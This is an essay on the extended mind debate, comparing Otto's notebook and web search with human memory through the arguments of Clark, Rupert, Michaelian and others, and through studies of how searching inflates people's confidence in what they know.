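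Spontaneous recall is a harder case for the parity argument. Suppose Inga's bus to the dentist crosses 53rd Street. The museum may come to mind without her trying to remember it, and she may decide to stop there on the way home. Otto could ride the same bus with the address in his notebook, and nothing would prompt him to look at it. The entry can affect his plans only after he thinks of a question it answers.

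A phone could give Otto the address without his asking, for example by buzzing whenever he came near the museum. But somebody has to decide in advance what will trigger the reminder, while almost anything might remind Inga of the museum, including a poster, the smell of paint or a conversation about another city. In the activation equation, the cues come from whatever she has in mind, and she doesn't have to choose them as search terms.

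People's memories sometimes arrive uninvited, which matters more for belief than for process. It makes little difference to the status of Otto's search once he has opened his notebook and begun to look for the address. But a standing belief normally affects what a person notices and plans even when she isn't looking for it, and a closed notebook can't do that. The successful models are of limited help here because most of them begin with a request, such as a letter of the alphabet, a query or a goal. In the model of wandering thought, a thought can move from one memory to another without a request, but Griffiths and colleagues tested this model only by giving people a letter and asking for a word.

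## Reading a record and reconstructing a memory

When Otto finds the right page, he reads the same marks he once made, unless somebody has altered the page. When Inga recalls the address, she partly rebuilds the memory from traces of the original experience and whatever else she knows or expects, rather than getting back a stored copy. Psychologists describe human memory as reconstructive because people do this each time they recall something.

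Well-known experiments show that people reconstruct memories. People study a list of related words, such as "bed", "dream" and "pyjamas", and later they often also remember "sleep", which wasn't on the list. Michaelian explains in *Is external memory memory?* (2012) that a memory can change while a person forms it, while it settles, and after she recalls it. Clark accepts this and gives the example of a witness to a car accident. An experimenter could lead the witness to misremember the car's colour, but the same trick wouldn't change an entry in a notebook.

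Some external stores don't return fixed marks either. Chatbots compose their answers, and Sonia's husband rebuilds his memories just as Inga does. But Otto's notebook and Greta's guidebook do return fixed marks, and several philosophers think this makes consulting them different in kind from remembering. Clark and Chalmers claim that Otto's reading is like introspection, but this doesn't address the objection, because it concerns how the information reaches him and not what happens to it in storage.

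### Interference and the generation effect

Rupert bases part of his case for the embedded view on experiments in which people learn pairs of words, such as the names of married couples. After people have learned, for example, that John is married to Sally, the experimenter tells them that everybody has divorced and remarried, and John's wife is now Mary. People learn the new couples significantly more slowly than they learned the old ones, and more slowly than they learn couples with entirely new names. Psychologists call this negative transfer. It is a form of interference, in which memories of similar things make one another harder to learn or recall.

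Rupert imagines someone doing the same task with a notepad. She writes down the first couples, sets the list aside, and writes down the new ones. When she hears "John", she reads "Mary" from the second list and is right the first time. The old list doesn't interfere, and she has no learning curve. She might lose a list, but there is no reason to think people lose lists at the same rate as they forget.

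Rupert also cites an advantage of human memory, the generation effect, because interference could easily be dismissed as a fault that good notebooks happen not to have. People remember material better when they have produced the connections in it themselves. In 1969, Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower gave one group of people sentences that linked pairs of words, such as "The cow chased the ball", and had another group make up their own. When later given "cow" and asked for the word paired with it, people who had made up their own sentences did significantly better.

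Rupert expects no such difference with notebooks, because a person who looks up "cow" will find "ball" beside it whoever made up the sentence. He allows that people might more easily find entries they wrote in a messy notebook themselves, but this should help just as much with sentences the experimenter made up. They could also write all the pairs on one page, making every pair equally easy to find.

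These notebook experiments are imaginary, and their predictions fit a tidy notebook best. If the museum moved and Otto wrote the new address on a fresh page without crossing out the old one, he could easily find the wrong address, a kind of interference. Rupert's better point is that people can avoid such effects in a notebook, whereas similar memories tend to interfere however people organise what they learn. To explain why, psychologists have to study how the brain stores memories.

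He also says a notebook would be almost useless in a long conversation, where each person keeps track of what both have said. Someone who tried to do this on paper would keep the other person waiting while she leafed through her notes. Chess masters also keep track from memory when they play as many as 30 blindfold games at once. But this shows only that a notebook can't do everything a memory does. It could still do what Inga's memory does for her on the way to the museum, where a few seconds make no difference.

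### Marks that mean something by convention

In *The bounds of cognition*, Adams and Aizawa (2001) distinguish written records from memories by how they get their meaning. The words "53rd Street" refer to a street only because English speakers use them that way, so their content is derived. Inga's memory of the address has underived content, which doesn't depend on such a convention. Adams and Aizawa propose that every cognitive process must involve some underived content.

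Philosophers disagree about where underived content comes from. On Fred Dretske's theory, roughly, a state means that something is present if its function within the system it belongs to is to indicate that thing. Adams and Aizawa don't commit themselves to one theory. They also don't think that location matters in itself. They point out that some spiders inject enzymes into their prey and suck out the partly digested tissue, so digestion sometimes takes place outside the body. Thinking could have taken place outside the body too, but they believe that in humans it doesn't.

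Clark's counterexample was a person who solves a problem by picturing overlapping circles, where the overlap stands for shared members only by convention. Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, reply that Clark has confused circles on paper with mental images of circles. The circles on paper get their meaning by convention, but it doesn't follow that the images do. Nobody could picture a car before someone invented it, yet we don't conclude that mental images are about cars by convention. They add that people can agree that a yellow flag means surrender because everyone can see the flag. People can't pick out the relevant states of their own brains, so they can't agree on what those states will mean.

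This is a good answer about the circles, but the condition does little to exclude Otto's notebook. Looking up an address involves Otto's wish to see the exhibition and his understanding of what he reads. These have underived content, so the whole process satisfies the condition. To exclude the notebook as a part of that process, Adams and Aizawa would need to require underived content in every part. They decline to do so because they think a mental language might include elements like punctuation marks, which have no content of their own.

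The condition has more force against the claim about belief. While the notebook is shut, the entry seems to get all its meaning from convention and Otto's intentions, and it would be strange for a belief to get its meaning that way. Even here, Rupert avoids the argument, because he thinks that calling the content of external records derived begs the question unless someone has first tried to apply the theories of content to them. A follower of Dretske, for instance, might say that the entry does have the function of indicating the address within a system made up of Otto and his notebook. Adams and Aizawa would reject that system, but what belongs to the system was the original dispute.

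### What memory is for

Michaelian thinks Clark and Chalmers rely on a simple picture of memory as a container. A person puts her beliefs in, they stay there unchanged, and she accepts them again when she takes them out. This picture fits Otto's notebook very well, but it doesn't fit human memory.

People also store things they don't believe, such as an interesting rumour. What they store depends largely on how relevant it is to them and how deeply they think about it. They don't automatically accept what they recall, either. They judge where a memory probably came from, using clues such as how detailed it is, a process psychologists call source monitoring. Someone who remembers locking the door but can't picture doing it today may decide the memory is from yesterday and go back to check. In Clark and Chalmers's account, Otto always has his notebook, can easily get at its contents, accepts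 them automatically and accepted them when he wrote them down. Michaelian finds that, of these four features, only constant access is clearly true of human memory.

Michaelian shows that Otto's notebook would also pass a looser list of conditions, but instead of adopting that list, he asks what memory is for, which he takes to depend on what it does and why it evolved. Some psychologists argue that remembering the past and imagining the future are two uses of a single ability. Both seem to rely on the same brain network, and people with amnesia have trouble with both. Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis suggest that memories are too fragmentary and fragile to be much good as an archive, but supply useful material for imagining what might happen. People design notebooks, by contrast, to keep information exactly as it was. Michaelian concludes that external memory is not a kind of memory,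 just as fool's gold is not a kind of gold.

Most of this evidence concerns episodic memory, or memory of events in a person's own life. A street address belongs to semantic memory, or memory for facts. Michaelian extends his conclusion to facts by appealing to models in which many memories share the same connections, so that storing one slightly alters others. He acknowledges that the argument depends on those models being roughly right. Even if they are, Inga's memory has preserved "53rd" without changing it to "54th", and it would be odd to call that accuracy incidental to the purpose of her memory for addresses. The essay *Natural Born Historians* proposes that human memory has evolved together with the objects people use to record the past, and that this may be partly why we expect memory to be accurate.

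Michaelian also uses "function" differently from Clark and Chalmers. He means what natural selection favoured memory for, whereas a functionalist means what a state does now. Even if remembering evolved to help people plan, Inga's stored address would still get her to 53rd Street in the museum case. So his argument shows that biologists might not want to classify notebooks with memories, but a functionalist can classify things by what they do now.

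### Confidence and error

Popple (2026) makes a more recent version of the objection that doesn't rely on evolution. *The Write Kind of Memory* accepts functionalism but argues that Otto's notebook still doesn't count as memory, because recall conveys how certain a piece of information is as well as the information itself, and retrieving a memory can revise it. In the notebook, the museum's address and what Otto had for lunch five years ago look equally certain.

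Clark and Chalmers could reply that notebooks go wrong too. Popple answers that a notebook goes wrong when something happens to it, such as a spill or a misreading, whereas people misremember through the same processes that let them remember. According to one theory Popple cites, people store both the exact details of an experience and its gist. The gist lasts longer and is more useful for reasoning, but it also leads people to remember related things that never happened. That would explain why people who study the words "bed" and "dream" falsely remember "sleep".

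A defender of the extended view may also say that the notebook was never meant to serve as memory on its own, and that Otto himself does the doubting when he reads an old entry. Popple replies that Otto and his notebook then divide the work. The notebook keeps a fixed record and Otto's brain evaluates it afterwards, whereas Inga's brain retrieves and reconstructs in a single process.

This describes the difference accurately, but Popple doesn't give a convincing reason why it should decide what counts as memory. Otto can read an entry, notice that it is several years old, and call the museum before setting out. He is then about as cautious with the address as Inga would be with a vague memory, though his doubts come a moment later than hers would. Popple also holds that the tendency to misremember is essential to memory. But if Inga never misremembered an address, her friends wouldn't say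 that she had stopped remembering.

### The Martian with images of text

Clark takes that thought further with his Martians, whose brains naturally store exact images of printed words. When a Martian needs a fact, the image goes to its visual cortex and it reads the words. Clark thinks we would have no hesitation in counting this storage as part of the Martian's mind. Farkas (2019), in *Extended mental features*, describes the Martian as an intermediate case that is meant to bring Otto and Inga together. It has the same kind of record as Otto and keeps it in the same place as Inga:

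| | Inga | The Martian | Otto |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record can change in storage | Yes | No | No |
| Similar records interfere with one another | Yes | No | No |
| The record consists of written words | No | Yes | Yes |
| The person has to read it | No | Yes | Yes |
| The person has to find it by hand | No | No | Yes |

If the Martian remembers, then a memory can be exact, free of interference and written in words. So none of these features is a reason to deny that Otto's notebook is part of his memory. Clark adds that a few people can recall a passage by picturing the page and reading it off. Many psychologists also once thought that the mind worked with stored text and rules, and as far as Clark knows, none of them concluded that people didn't think.

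Clark's history makes the point well, but it shows less than he needs. People knew what water was before they knew it contained hydrogen, and they would still have called it water if they had believed it was a simple element. It doesn't follow that a liquid without hydrogen could be water. Likewise, psychologists could have been wrong about how memory works while still using the word "memory" for whatever people actually have. In his comparison with fool's gold, Michaelian treats memory as a natural kind that science can discover more about. The Martian is a better reply to Michaelian, because most of us would still say it remembers after we learned exactly how its brain works.

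Terry Dartnall put a different problem to Clark. If a surgeon put a chip containing a treatise on nuclear physics into someone's head, that person wouldn't thereby know nuclear physics, and might not even be able to read the language the treatise is in. Clark compares this to memorizing a Latin text without understanding it, which he thinks still gives a person some kind of knowledge. But that person knows only how the Latin goes, not what it means. Someone could similarly describe the Martian as remembering the words "The museum is on 53rd Street" and working out from them where the museum is. Since the Martian reads its own language fluently, it seems natural to say that it knew the address all along, but working out where the museum is depends more on its reading than Clark suggests.

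In the last row of the table, the Martian doesn't take anything out of a pocket, so its case can't show that a record outside the body is a memory. It also isn't surprising that a strange enough creature could have an extended mind. According to *Andy Clark on intrinsic content and extended cognition*, many theories of mind allow this, and the radical claim is that human thinking extends into tools in many everyday cases. The Martian case removes some objections to that claim but doesn't establish it.

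### Who chooses the level of detail

Whether Otto's notebook plays the role of a memory depends on how much detail the description of that role includes. Inga, the Martian and Otto all fit a coarse description, which might require only that a memory keep information and make it available to guide what a person does. A finer description that includes interference and the generation effect excludes Otto and the Martian.

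Clark relies on our ordinary understanding of thinking, which he says we already use to recognise thinking in other animals, even though their brains work differently from ours. Rupert replies that common sense is against Clark, because it sounds absurd to say "Yesterday I saw my memory of last week's trip to the beach." He infers that nobody can literally see a memory, whereas Otto would see one if his notebook entry were a memory. But if a surgeon used a mirror to show a patient the part of her brain that stored the trip, she would be looking at her memory, or at least at its physical record, even though it would sound odd to say so. The oddness of Rupert's sentence is therefore weak evidence that memories can't be seen. It does suggest that our ordinary understanding is clearer about the Martian than about Otto, whose case was the one that needed settling.

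Rupert thinks supporters of the extended view should accept the roles that the best psychological theories describe, since they often present their view as a contribution to the science of the mind. Those theories have to account for interference and the generation effect. Anyone who prefers the broader category Rupert calls generic memory, which covers any access to stored information, has to show that it explains something. He imagines Otto writing down pairs of words while Sarah memorises them. The two will perform differently in a test, and the fact that both have access to the pairs can't explain why.

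Generic memory can explain other things, such as why both can answer on Friday about pairs they encountered on Monday, while someone who never encountered them can't. So whether it is useful depends on the question. Rupert replies that the embedded view can explain this equally well by saying that Otto remembers to consult his notebook. He is right, so the coarse category, though legitimate, gives no reason to prefer the extended view.

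Clark doubts that a fine-grained description of memory fits even the brain. He suspects that processes inside the head differ from one another as much as they differ from processes that use external tools. If psychologists can call several unlike systems memory, they might include a notebook too. Rupert points out that much of the data on human remembering and forgetting follows the same mathematical laws, and that there is little reason to expect notebooks to follow them. Psychologists who think the brain's memory systems have little in common also tend to doubt that memory is a single category, which wouldn't help Clark's argument.

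Clark also suggests that a science of storing, transforming and retrieving information could cover both Otto's brain and his notebook. Adams and Aizawa object that DVD players and digital cameras process information too, but can't recognise faces over a range of conditions, as a brain can. That contrast is out of date, because phones now recognise faces, but we still learn little about memory from a category that includes DVD players. Mark Sprevak has used his own Martian example to argue that a role defined coarsely enough to include Martians also includes far too much else.

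The best guide to which details of memory's role matter may be the claim that the role has to support. Clark and Chalmers claim that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up. A detail is relevant to that claim if its absence would change what a person thinks or does, given what she has stored. The generation effect fails this test, because if Inga had learned the address as easily from a friend's sentence as from her own, nobody would deny on that basis that she believed it. Interference while learning a list fails for the same reason.

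What a memory does before retrieval passes the test. Clark admits that Otto's entry takes no part in the "ongoing underground reorganizations" of human memory, but says that once Otto calls upon it, it affects his behaviour as a stored belief would. That describes only what happens from retrieval onward, and the dispute is over whether Otto had the belief before then. Clark can answer that a standing belief is only a readiness to guide thought when needed. But Inga's stored address might also occur to her unprompted on a bus, or affect how she understands a remark about midtown traffic. A description of belief that leaves this out may be enough to explain Otto's walk, but it is too coarse to support the claim that he already had the belief.

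### Exograms and engrams

John Sutton, Richard Menary and others argue that external records are valuable because they differ from what the brain stores. This defense of the extended mind, called complementarity, does not require notebooks to resemble memories. Sutton writes that inner and outer parts of a system can "play different roles and have different properties" while contributing jointly to thought.

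Sutton takes the contrast between the two kinds of record from the psychologist Merlin Donald. An engram is a memory trace in the brain, and an exogram is a symbol that people store outside it. Donald borrowed the term "engram" from Karl Lashley. Engrams may blend with one another and affect a person's thinking even when she isn't recalling them, while exograms stay separate and do nothing until someone reads them. Donald dates the first exograms to about 40,000 years ago, when people began to decorate bodies and graves, and thinks they eventually let people develop formal arguments, systematic classifications and theories.

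Long multiplication, Menary's example of thinking on paper, shows why the difference helps. Adams and Aizawa open their article with the problem 347 × 957. Someone working on paper first multiplies 347 by 7 and writes 2,429. She then works out 17,350 and 312,300 and adds all three to get 332,079. The 2,429 has to stay unchanged while she works through the later steps. If it drifted towards similar numbers nearby, the way numbers in her memory do, she would get the wrong answer.

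Michaelian recommends this approach, even though he denies that external memory is memory. He lists several tasks that exograms suit, such as keeping similar items distinct, storing facts unrelated to anything else a person knows, and preserving information she may not need for years. He also thinks Otto is a misleading example, because a notebook can't simply replace a failing memory. A real Otto would struggle to find entries and have to sort through outdated ones. And if notebooks were good substitutes, losing one's memory wouldn't be so devastating.

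The two kinds of record can also contribute to a single memory. *Extended mind and artifactual autobiographical memory* discusses lifelogging, the use of technology to record daily life, and argues that someone who depends heavily on an object to remember an experience reconstructs it from information in both the object and her brain. A photograph of a birthday party might give her the faces and the cake, while her brain adds that the host was in a bad mood, so neither record contains the whole memory. This is an attractive description of how people use photographs, and it starts from the fact that memory is reconstructive instead of treating that as an obstacle.

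Anyone who believed that Inga's memory was part of her mind had to answer the parity argument by finding a relevant difference between her case and Otto's. Defenders of complementarity, however, grant such differences from the start, and they offer no similar reason to extend the mind from the brain to the notebook. Adams and Aizawa describe the multiplication in nearly the same way as Menary could, but conclude that the paper is a tool that reduces the brain's work. Defenders of complementarity therefore need another way to show that the paper is part of the person's thinking but the sharpener that keeps her pencil usable is not. They also lose most of the case for Otto's standing belief, which depended on the notebook entry doing what Inga's stored address does.

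The parity principle can hold despite this, since on Wheeler's reading an outside process can pass its test without resembling anything in a human brain. Michaelian thinks external memory clearly passes, because something in the head that kept perfect records for its owner would be cognitive even if it wasn't memory. He bases that judgement, as Clark does, on what we would say about a creature like the Martian.

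## Trusting the result and connecting it to other beliefs

When Otto reads "53rd Street" in his notebook, he sets off without calling the museum to check or wondering who wrote the entry. Greta might reasonably be more careful, since guidebooks go out of date, and Walter may have to decide which of several websites to believe. Clark and Chalmers think that Otto's unhesitating trust is part of what makes the entry one of his beliefs. But a belief is also connected to a person's other beliefs, and it is less clear that a notebook entry is.

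### Four features and three conditions

Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of the notebook that make them confident about Otto's beliefs:

1. The notebook is a constant in Otto's life. If it might contain something relevant, he rarely acts without looking.
2. He can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
3. When he finds something in it, he automatically endorses it, meaning that he accepts it as true.
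4. He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers consider the first three conditions crucial but have doubts about past endorsement, because people may be able to acquire beliefs without ever consciously accepting them, for instance through subliminal perception. They also raise the problem of tampering and leave it open. Suppose a prankster neatly changes 53rd Street to 51st Street in Otto's notebook. If past endorsement doesn't matter, Otto instantly acquires the belief that the museum is on 51st Street, perhaps while asleep. Requiring past endorsement avoids this odd result, since Otto never accepted the new address.

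Requiring past endorsement also causes a problem. Heersmink and Sutton (2018), in *Cognition and the Web*, describe an example from the philosopher David Ludwig. Laura corrects one fact in a Wikipedia article, leaves another unchanged, and later forgets which one she corrected. She looks up both facts in the same way and relies on them equally, yet she has endorsed only one of them in the past. Clark and Chalmers hold that something is a belief mainly because of the role it plays now, so they can't easily explain why Laura's forgotten edit should matter.

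In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark gives three conditions for trust and access, and past endorsement is not among them. First, the store must be reliably available and the person must typically use it. Otto, for example, won't say he doesn't know something until he has checked his notebook. Second, the person must more or less automatically endorse what they find, trusting it about as much as a clear memory. Third, they must be able to get at the information easily when they need it.

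Clark applies these conditions briefly. Otto's notebook passes, and so would a suitable brain implant. A book in Clark's home library fails, as does mobile access to Google, and other people usually fail too. He gives a reason only for Google, which he says fails the condition about endorsement. With the other details filled in, the comparison looks roughly like this:

| Store | Available and typically used | Automatically endorsed | Easily accessed | Clark's verdict |
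|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otto's notebook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| A book in a home library | Only at home, and seldom used | Often | Not usually | Fails |
| Greta's guidebook index | Only since she bought it | Probably | Yes, if she knows the name | None given |
| A search engine on a phone | Yes, with a signal | No, according to Clark | Yes, for simple facts | Fails |

The book in the home library seems to fall short more from lack of use than from lack of trust. Most people trust a good encyclopedia at least as much as their own memory, but they don't carry it with them and seldom open it. Greta finds her index easy to use and probably believes what it leads her to, so her guidebook falls short mainly because it is new. If she carried the same copy around New York for ten years and looked everything up in it, her case would be much closer to Otto's, though the book's text would be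 the same. She would still differ from him because she didn't put the information there herself.

In 1998, Clark and Chalmers wrote that the internet was "likely to fail on multiple counts" unless its user was unusually trusting, skilled with computers and reliant on them. Smartphones have since resolved most of the worries about availability, but in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, Smart (2017) argues that one remains. Otto's notebook contains the museum's address, but Walter's phone only gives him access to it, so in a tunnel with no signal he can't find the museum, even with the phone in his hand. Smart concludes that the availability of the information matters, not which device delivers it, and the condition about easy access already covers availability.

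Smart had earlier complained that people have to scroll through long web pages to find a single fact, but he also describes asking Siri, Apple's voice assistant, when Charles Darwin was born and hearing the date almost immediately. Otto would probably take longer to find the right page. That leaves trust as the main obstacle to counting a search engine as part of a person's mind. Heersmink and Sutton report that Clark added another obstacle in 2008, which is that Google users haven't endorsed the information in the past. He thereby brought back past endorsement, a feature he had dropped. In 2014, writing with Harry Halpin and Michael Wheeler, he accepted that information on the web might become part of a person's cognitive equipment if it was integrated in the right way.

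Clark and Chalmers also suggest that if a person often answers "I don't know" when she could have consulted her personal organiser, its contents count less clearly as her beliefs. Ferguson, McLean and Risko's participants said "I don't know" slightly more often when they had the internet, which suggests they didn't think they already knew what was on it. This is weak evidence, because participants in that experiment got to the search by saying "I don't know". But it fits the way people talk. Walter would naturally say he doesn't know where the museum is and then offer to look it up.

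### Should Otto check his notebook?

Clark's answer to Sterelny's worry about tampering relied on Otto's trusting his notebook without checking it. Clark says that if Otto noticed somebody interfering with the entries and became cautious, the notebook would stop being part of his mind, as it presumably would if his suspicions were mistaken. He compares Otto to a person who begins to suspect that aliens are putting thoughts into her head, and therefore treats her own thoughts as warily as other people treat things they see.

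It follows that a false rumour could make Otto lose thousands of beliefs in an afternoon, without a word in his notebook changing. This sounds absurd, but Clark's answer is at least consistent, because something similar could happen to Inga. If a doctor told her that a drug had scrambled her memory for addresses, she would stop relying on it, and we might well say she no longer believed the museum was on 53rd Street.

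Sensible caution about a notebook conflicts with treating it as part of the mind. If people can tamper with Otto's notebook, he would be wise to check it, but the more he checks it, the less it works like a memory. Philosophers call this the extended knowledge dilemma. Smart and Clowes (2021), in *Intellectual Virtues and Internet-Extended Knowledge*, quote Clark's statement of the dilemma, in which a notebook that needs active "epistemic hygiene" looks like an external resource "in need of careful handling".

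How bad the dilemma is depends on how much checking the trust condition allows. Michaelian pointed out that people don't automatically accept everything they remember. In a passage that Smart quotes, Clark replies that the checks the brain automatically applies to memories also apply to what Otto reads in his notebook. On this reading, the condition rules out only scrutiny beyond what a person gives her own memory. This repair is sensible, and it makes the condition something psychologists could measure.

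Smart adds that nobody should assume people scrutinise web pages just because they ought to. Heersmink and Sutton cite an eye-tracking study in which college students preferred links near the top of Google's results even when the summaries were less relevant to their task. For people like these, Clark's reason for excluding Google may be false. Awkwardly, a gullible person would then have a larger mind than a careful one. Clark and Chalmers seem prepared to accept this, since they thought being unusually trusting was one of the things that might allow the internet to count as part of the mind.

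The philosopher Lukas Schwengerer argues that a good user of Google has intellectual virtues such as open-mindedness, compares several results and doesn't take the first one at face value. Part of his evidence is a search by the philosopher Michael Lynch, who asked Google what had happened to the dinosaurs. A passage from a creationist website about how the Bible explains dinosaurs appeared at the top of the page. Someone with the virtues Schwengerer describes can't also endorse search results automatically, so he thinks automatic endorsement shouldn't be necessary for an extended mind.

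Smart and Clowes are less worried about the web. They repeated Lynch's search in October 2020 and got an answer about an extinction 65.5 million years ago, with the creationist passage halfway down the second page of results. They also asked Google ten questions about history, such as who Louis XVI's wife was, and it answered all ten correctly. They acknowledge that this is a very small test. We can also learn little from it about controversial subjects, on which people have more reason to mislead.

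Smart and Clowes's better suggestion is that a person can first find out which systems are reliable for which purposes, and then accept their results without checking each time. They compare this to friendship, in which people come to trust each other and then stop monitoring every move. Someone might trust Google's direct answer to a question about a date but remain wary of the pages it lists.

This works well for a notebook in which only its owner writes. It works less well for the web, where pages and rankings can change after the user has stopped checking. Smart and Clowes concede that automatic endorsement would be a poor basis for knowledge if a system's reliability varied from year to year. But the dilemma concerns knowledge more than belief. A person who never checks anything may have many false or unjustified beliefs, but they are still her beliefs. So Walter's carelessness might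 be a reason to deny that he knew the address before he looked it up, but not a reason to deny that he believed it.

### Integration as a matter of degree

Schwengerer replaces the requirement of automatic endorsement with an approach that Heersmink developed and that Heersmink and Sutton apply to the web. They think philosophers have spent too long asking whether the web does or doesn't extend the mind. Conditions such as trust and availability come in degrees, so Heersmink and Sutton describe how closely a person and a tool work together on eight scales. They rate several websites for a typical college student, partly from surveys and partly from their own judgement:

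| Scale | What it describes | Wikipedia | Google Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow | Whether information only comes from the tool or goes both ways | One-way | Two-way |
| Accessibility | How reliably the person can get the information | High | High |
| Durability | How regularly and for how long she uses the tool | Low to high | High |
| Trust | How far she takes the information to be true | Medium to high | High |
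| Procedural transparency | How little she has to think about operating it | High | High |
| Informational transparency | How easily she understands the information | High | Low to medium |
| Individualisation | How far the tool suits her in particular | None | High |
| Transformation | How much it changes the way she thinks and remembers | Low to medium | High |
| Overall integration | | Low to medium | Medium to high |

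Heersmink and Sutton conclude that most websites aren't deeply integrated with their users and work more like scaffolding for memory. They are more willing to count calendars, shopping lists and notes that a person keeps online, because she enters the information herself and comes back to it later. Clark and Chalmers had made a similar exception in 1998 for some files on a person's own computer.

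The scales are useful for describing how a change in technology affects people. Putting Otto's notes on a phone might make them quicker to search but unavailable when the battery runs out. The scales are harder to use for deciding what he believes. Google scores higher than Wikipedia partly because Heersmink and Sutton reinterpret trust in a search engine as confidence in its suggestions and its ranking of pages. A student can trust the ranking completely without already believing what the top page says about the museum. There is also no rule for combining the scales, so we can't tell how much extra durability would make up for a lack of trust.

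Schwengerer needs these trade-offs because he wants high scores elsewhere to compensate for a user's caution. Smart and Clowes object that raising the other scores can give the user more reasons to be cautious. Individualised search results may be biased towards what she already thinks, and information may seem true just because it is very easy to take in. A careful user would therefore want to guard against these features too, and it isn't clear that enough of them would be left to make Google part of her mind.

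Heersmink and Sutton can reply that they were not trying to find the point at which a tool becomes part of the mind. That is a reasonable choice for psychologists who want to study how people use the web. It leaves open whether Otto believed the address before he looked, though Clark and Chalmers accept that this question may have no definite answer in some intermediate cases.

### When the museum moves

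As Farkas pointed out, Otto has to correct related entries by hand if the museum moves. Suppose he and Inga have both stored the fact that the museum is a ten-minute walk from home, and then hear that it has moved to Brooklyn. Inga will probably stop expecting to walk there in ten minutes, without going through her beliefs one by one. Otto may correct the address straight away, but the old walking time, written 30 pages later, will stay in his notebook until he finds that page.

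The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf thinks this is a reason to deny that the entries are beliefs. In *Patrolling the Mind's Boundaries*, he argues that a person's beliefs are normally integrated, so that learning one thing changes other beliefs that depend on it. His objection also applies to Clark's Martian if the images of text in its brain never affect one another, so it doesn't depend on where the notebook is.

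But the brain also fails to update itself. In the experiment with married couples that Rupert cites, for instance, the old pairs interfered with the new ones. In a 1994 study by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire, one of which mentioned cans of paint and gas cylinders in a closet. A later report said that the closet had been empty. Many people remembered this correction but still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire, such as the thick smoke.

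Beliefs can also conflict for years without anyone noticing. The philosopher David Lewis recalled that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true, but he believed all three and used different ones on different occasions. A theory on which beliefs always update one another would have to deny that he did, so belief can't require perfect integration.

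Weiskopf needs only the weaker claim that beliefs are usually integrated to some extent. After Inga hears that the museum has moved to Brooklyn, she may go on believing for a while that it is a ten-minute walk away. But when she next thinks of walking there, she will probably remember the move and correct herself. Otto can't count on this. He reads in his notebook that the museum is ten minutes away, doesn't remember that it has moved, and starts walking. A healthy person with the same notebook would probably catch the mistake, but by using her own memory. The notebook doesn't help either of them make its entries consistent.

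Whether this disqualifies Otto's entries depends on how much integration a belief needs. Clark favours a fairly undemanding standard, on which the information must guide a person's choices and reasoning in ways that wouldn't cause "constant misunderstandings and upsets" in a human community. Otto might meet this standard most of the time. A friend's birthday, for example, is unlikely to need updating, and few other entries depend on it. The museum's address causes more trouble. Otto might tell a friend that the museum has moved to Brooklyn and, a minute later, suggest walking there in time for lunch. If this happened once, he would be no worse off than Lewis. If it happened every time something in the city changed, his notebook would fail Clark's own test. So Weiskopf's objection is strong mainly for facts that change or that support many others.

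The objection also depends partly on the notebook being paper. Smart suggests that online systems that draw inferences from their data could keep a person's records up to date and consistent, in which case a phone might be a better example of an extended mind than Otto's notebook. A map app already does something like this, because it uses the museum's current address to calculate the walking time instead of storing the time separately. Such a system updates only the connections its designers provided for, but within those limits it may do better than Inga's brain.

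### Mistaking found answers for remembered ones

Clark excluded Google, arguing that people scrutinise what they find there. But several experiments suggest that people sometimes mistake what they have found online for something they already knew.

Adrian Ward of the University of Texas at Austin published eight of these experiments in 2021, with 1,917 participants. *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* (Sanchez, 2022) describes each one. In the first, people answered ten general knowledge questions, either unaided or with Google, and then rated their own mental abilities. Those with Google got more answers right and also rated their own memories more highly. In the third, people who had used Google on one test expected to do better on a second test without Google, but they did no better than people who had not used it.

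Two changes to the procedure removed the effect. In one experiment, people who had to write down their own answers before searching were less confident in their abilities than people who went straight to Google, and expected to know less on a future test. In another, people who used a version of Google that took 25 seconds to show its results were no more confident than people without Google. McCombs School of Business' *We're Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are*, from Ward's own university, attributes the effect partly to the speed of searching. With ordinary Google, the answer arrives before people have finished searching their memories, so they don't find out that they would have failed to remember it. Writing an answer first, or waiting 25 seconds, gives them time to notice.

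The final experiment tested more directly for confusion about sources. People answered 50 questions using their own knowledge, Google or Wikipedia. They then saw the same questions mixed with 20 new ones and had to say whether they had used their own knowledge or the internet. Google users were less accurate than Wikipedia users, and more often credited their own memories with answers they had found online. Ward's explanation is that the text around an answer on a Wikipedia page reminds people that they looked it up.

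Some of the difference in people's ratings may simply come from the difficulty of the test. *The influence of general knowledge test performance on self-ratings* found in two experiments that taking a hard general knowledge test makes people think less of their own memory, knowledge and intelligence. So the people without Google in Ward's first experiment may have felt worse about themselves, whatever Google did for the others. Ward's fourth experiment suggests that success matters too. He told some people without Google that they had got eight out of ten right, and those who believed him were as confident in their memories as people who had used Google. But success can't be the whole explanation, because people with the slow version presumably found the answers too.

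Nine earlier experiments, which Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil published in 2015, largely avoid this problem. In one, some people searched for a website that explained how a zipper works, while others read the same explanation without searching. Neither group had just failed a test. According to a World Economic Forum article (2015), the searchers then rated their understanding of unrelated subjects substantially higher. The effect appeared even when the search didn't turn up a full answer.

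The zipper result is stranger than Ward's because the searchers hadn't looked up the unrelated subjects, so they can't have been mistaking particular answers for memories. They may instead have been counting what they could easily find out as part of what they knew. Fisher and colleagues considered whether searchers were just using a broader idea of knowledge. Carter and Gordon (2017), in *What is Google Doing to Us?*, report that three of the experiments gave evidence against this explanation and against general overconfidence.

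Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, ran four experiments and again found that people who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain things higher than people who only read the explanations. A Duke University dissertation, *Searching for Information in the Digital Age*, reports nine experiments and concludes that whether searching inflates confidence depends on the cues people have during the search. This fits Ward's finding that a delay makes a difference.

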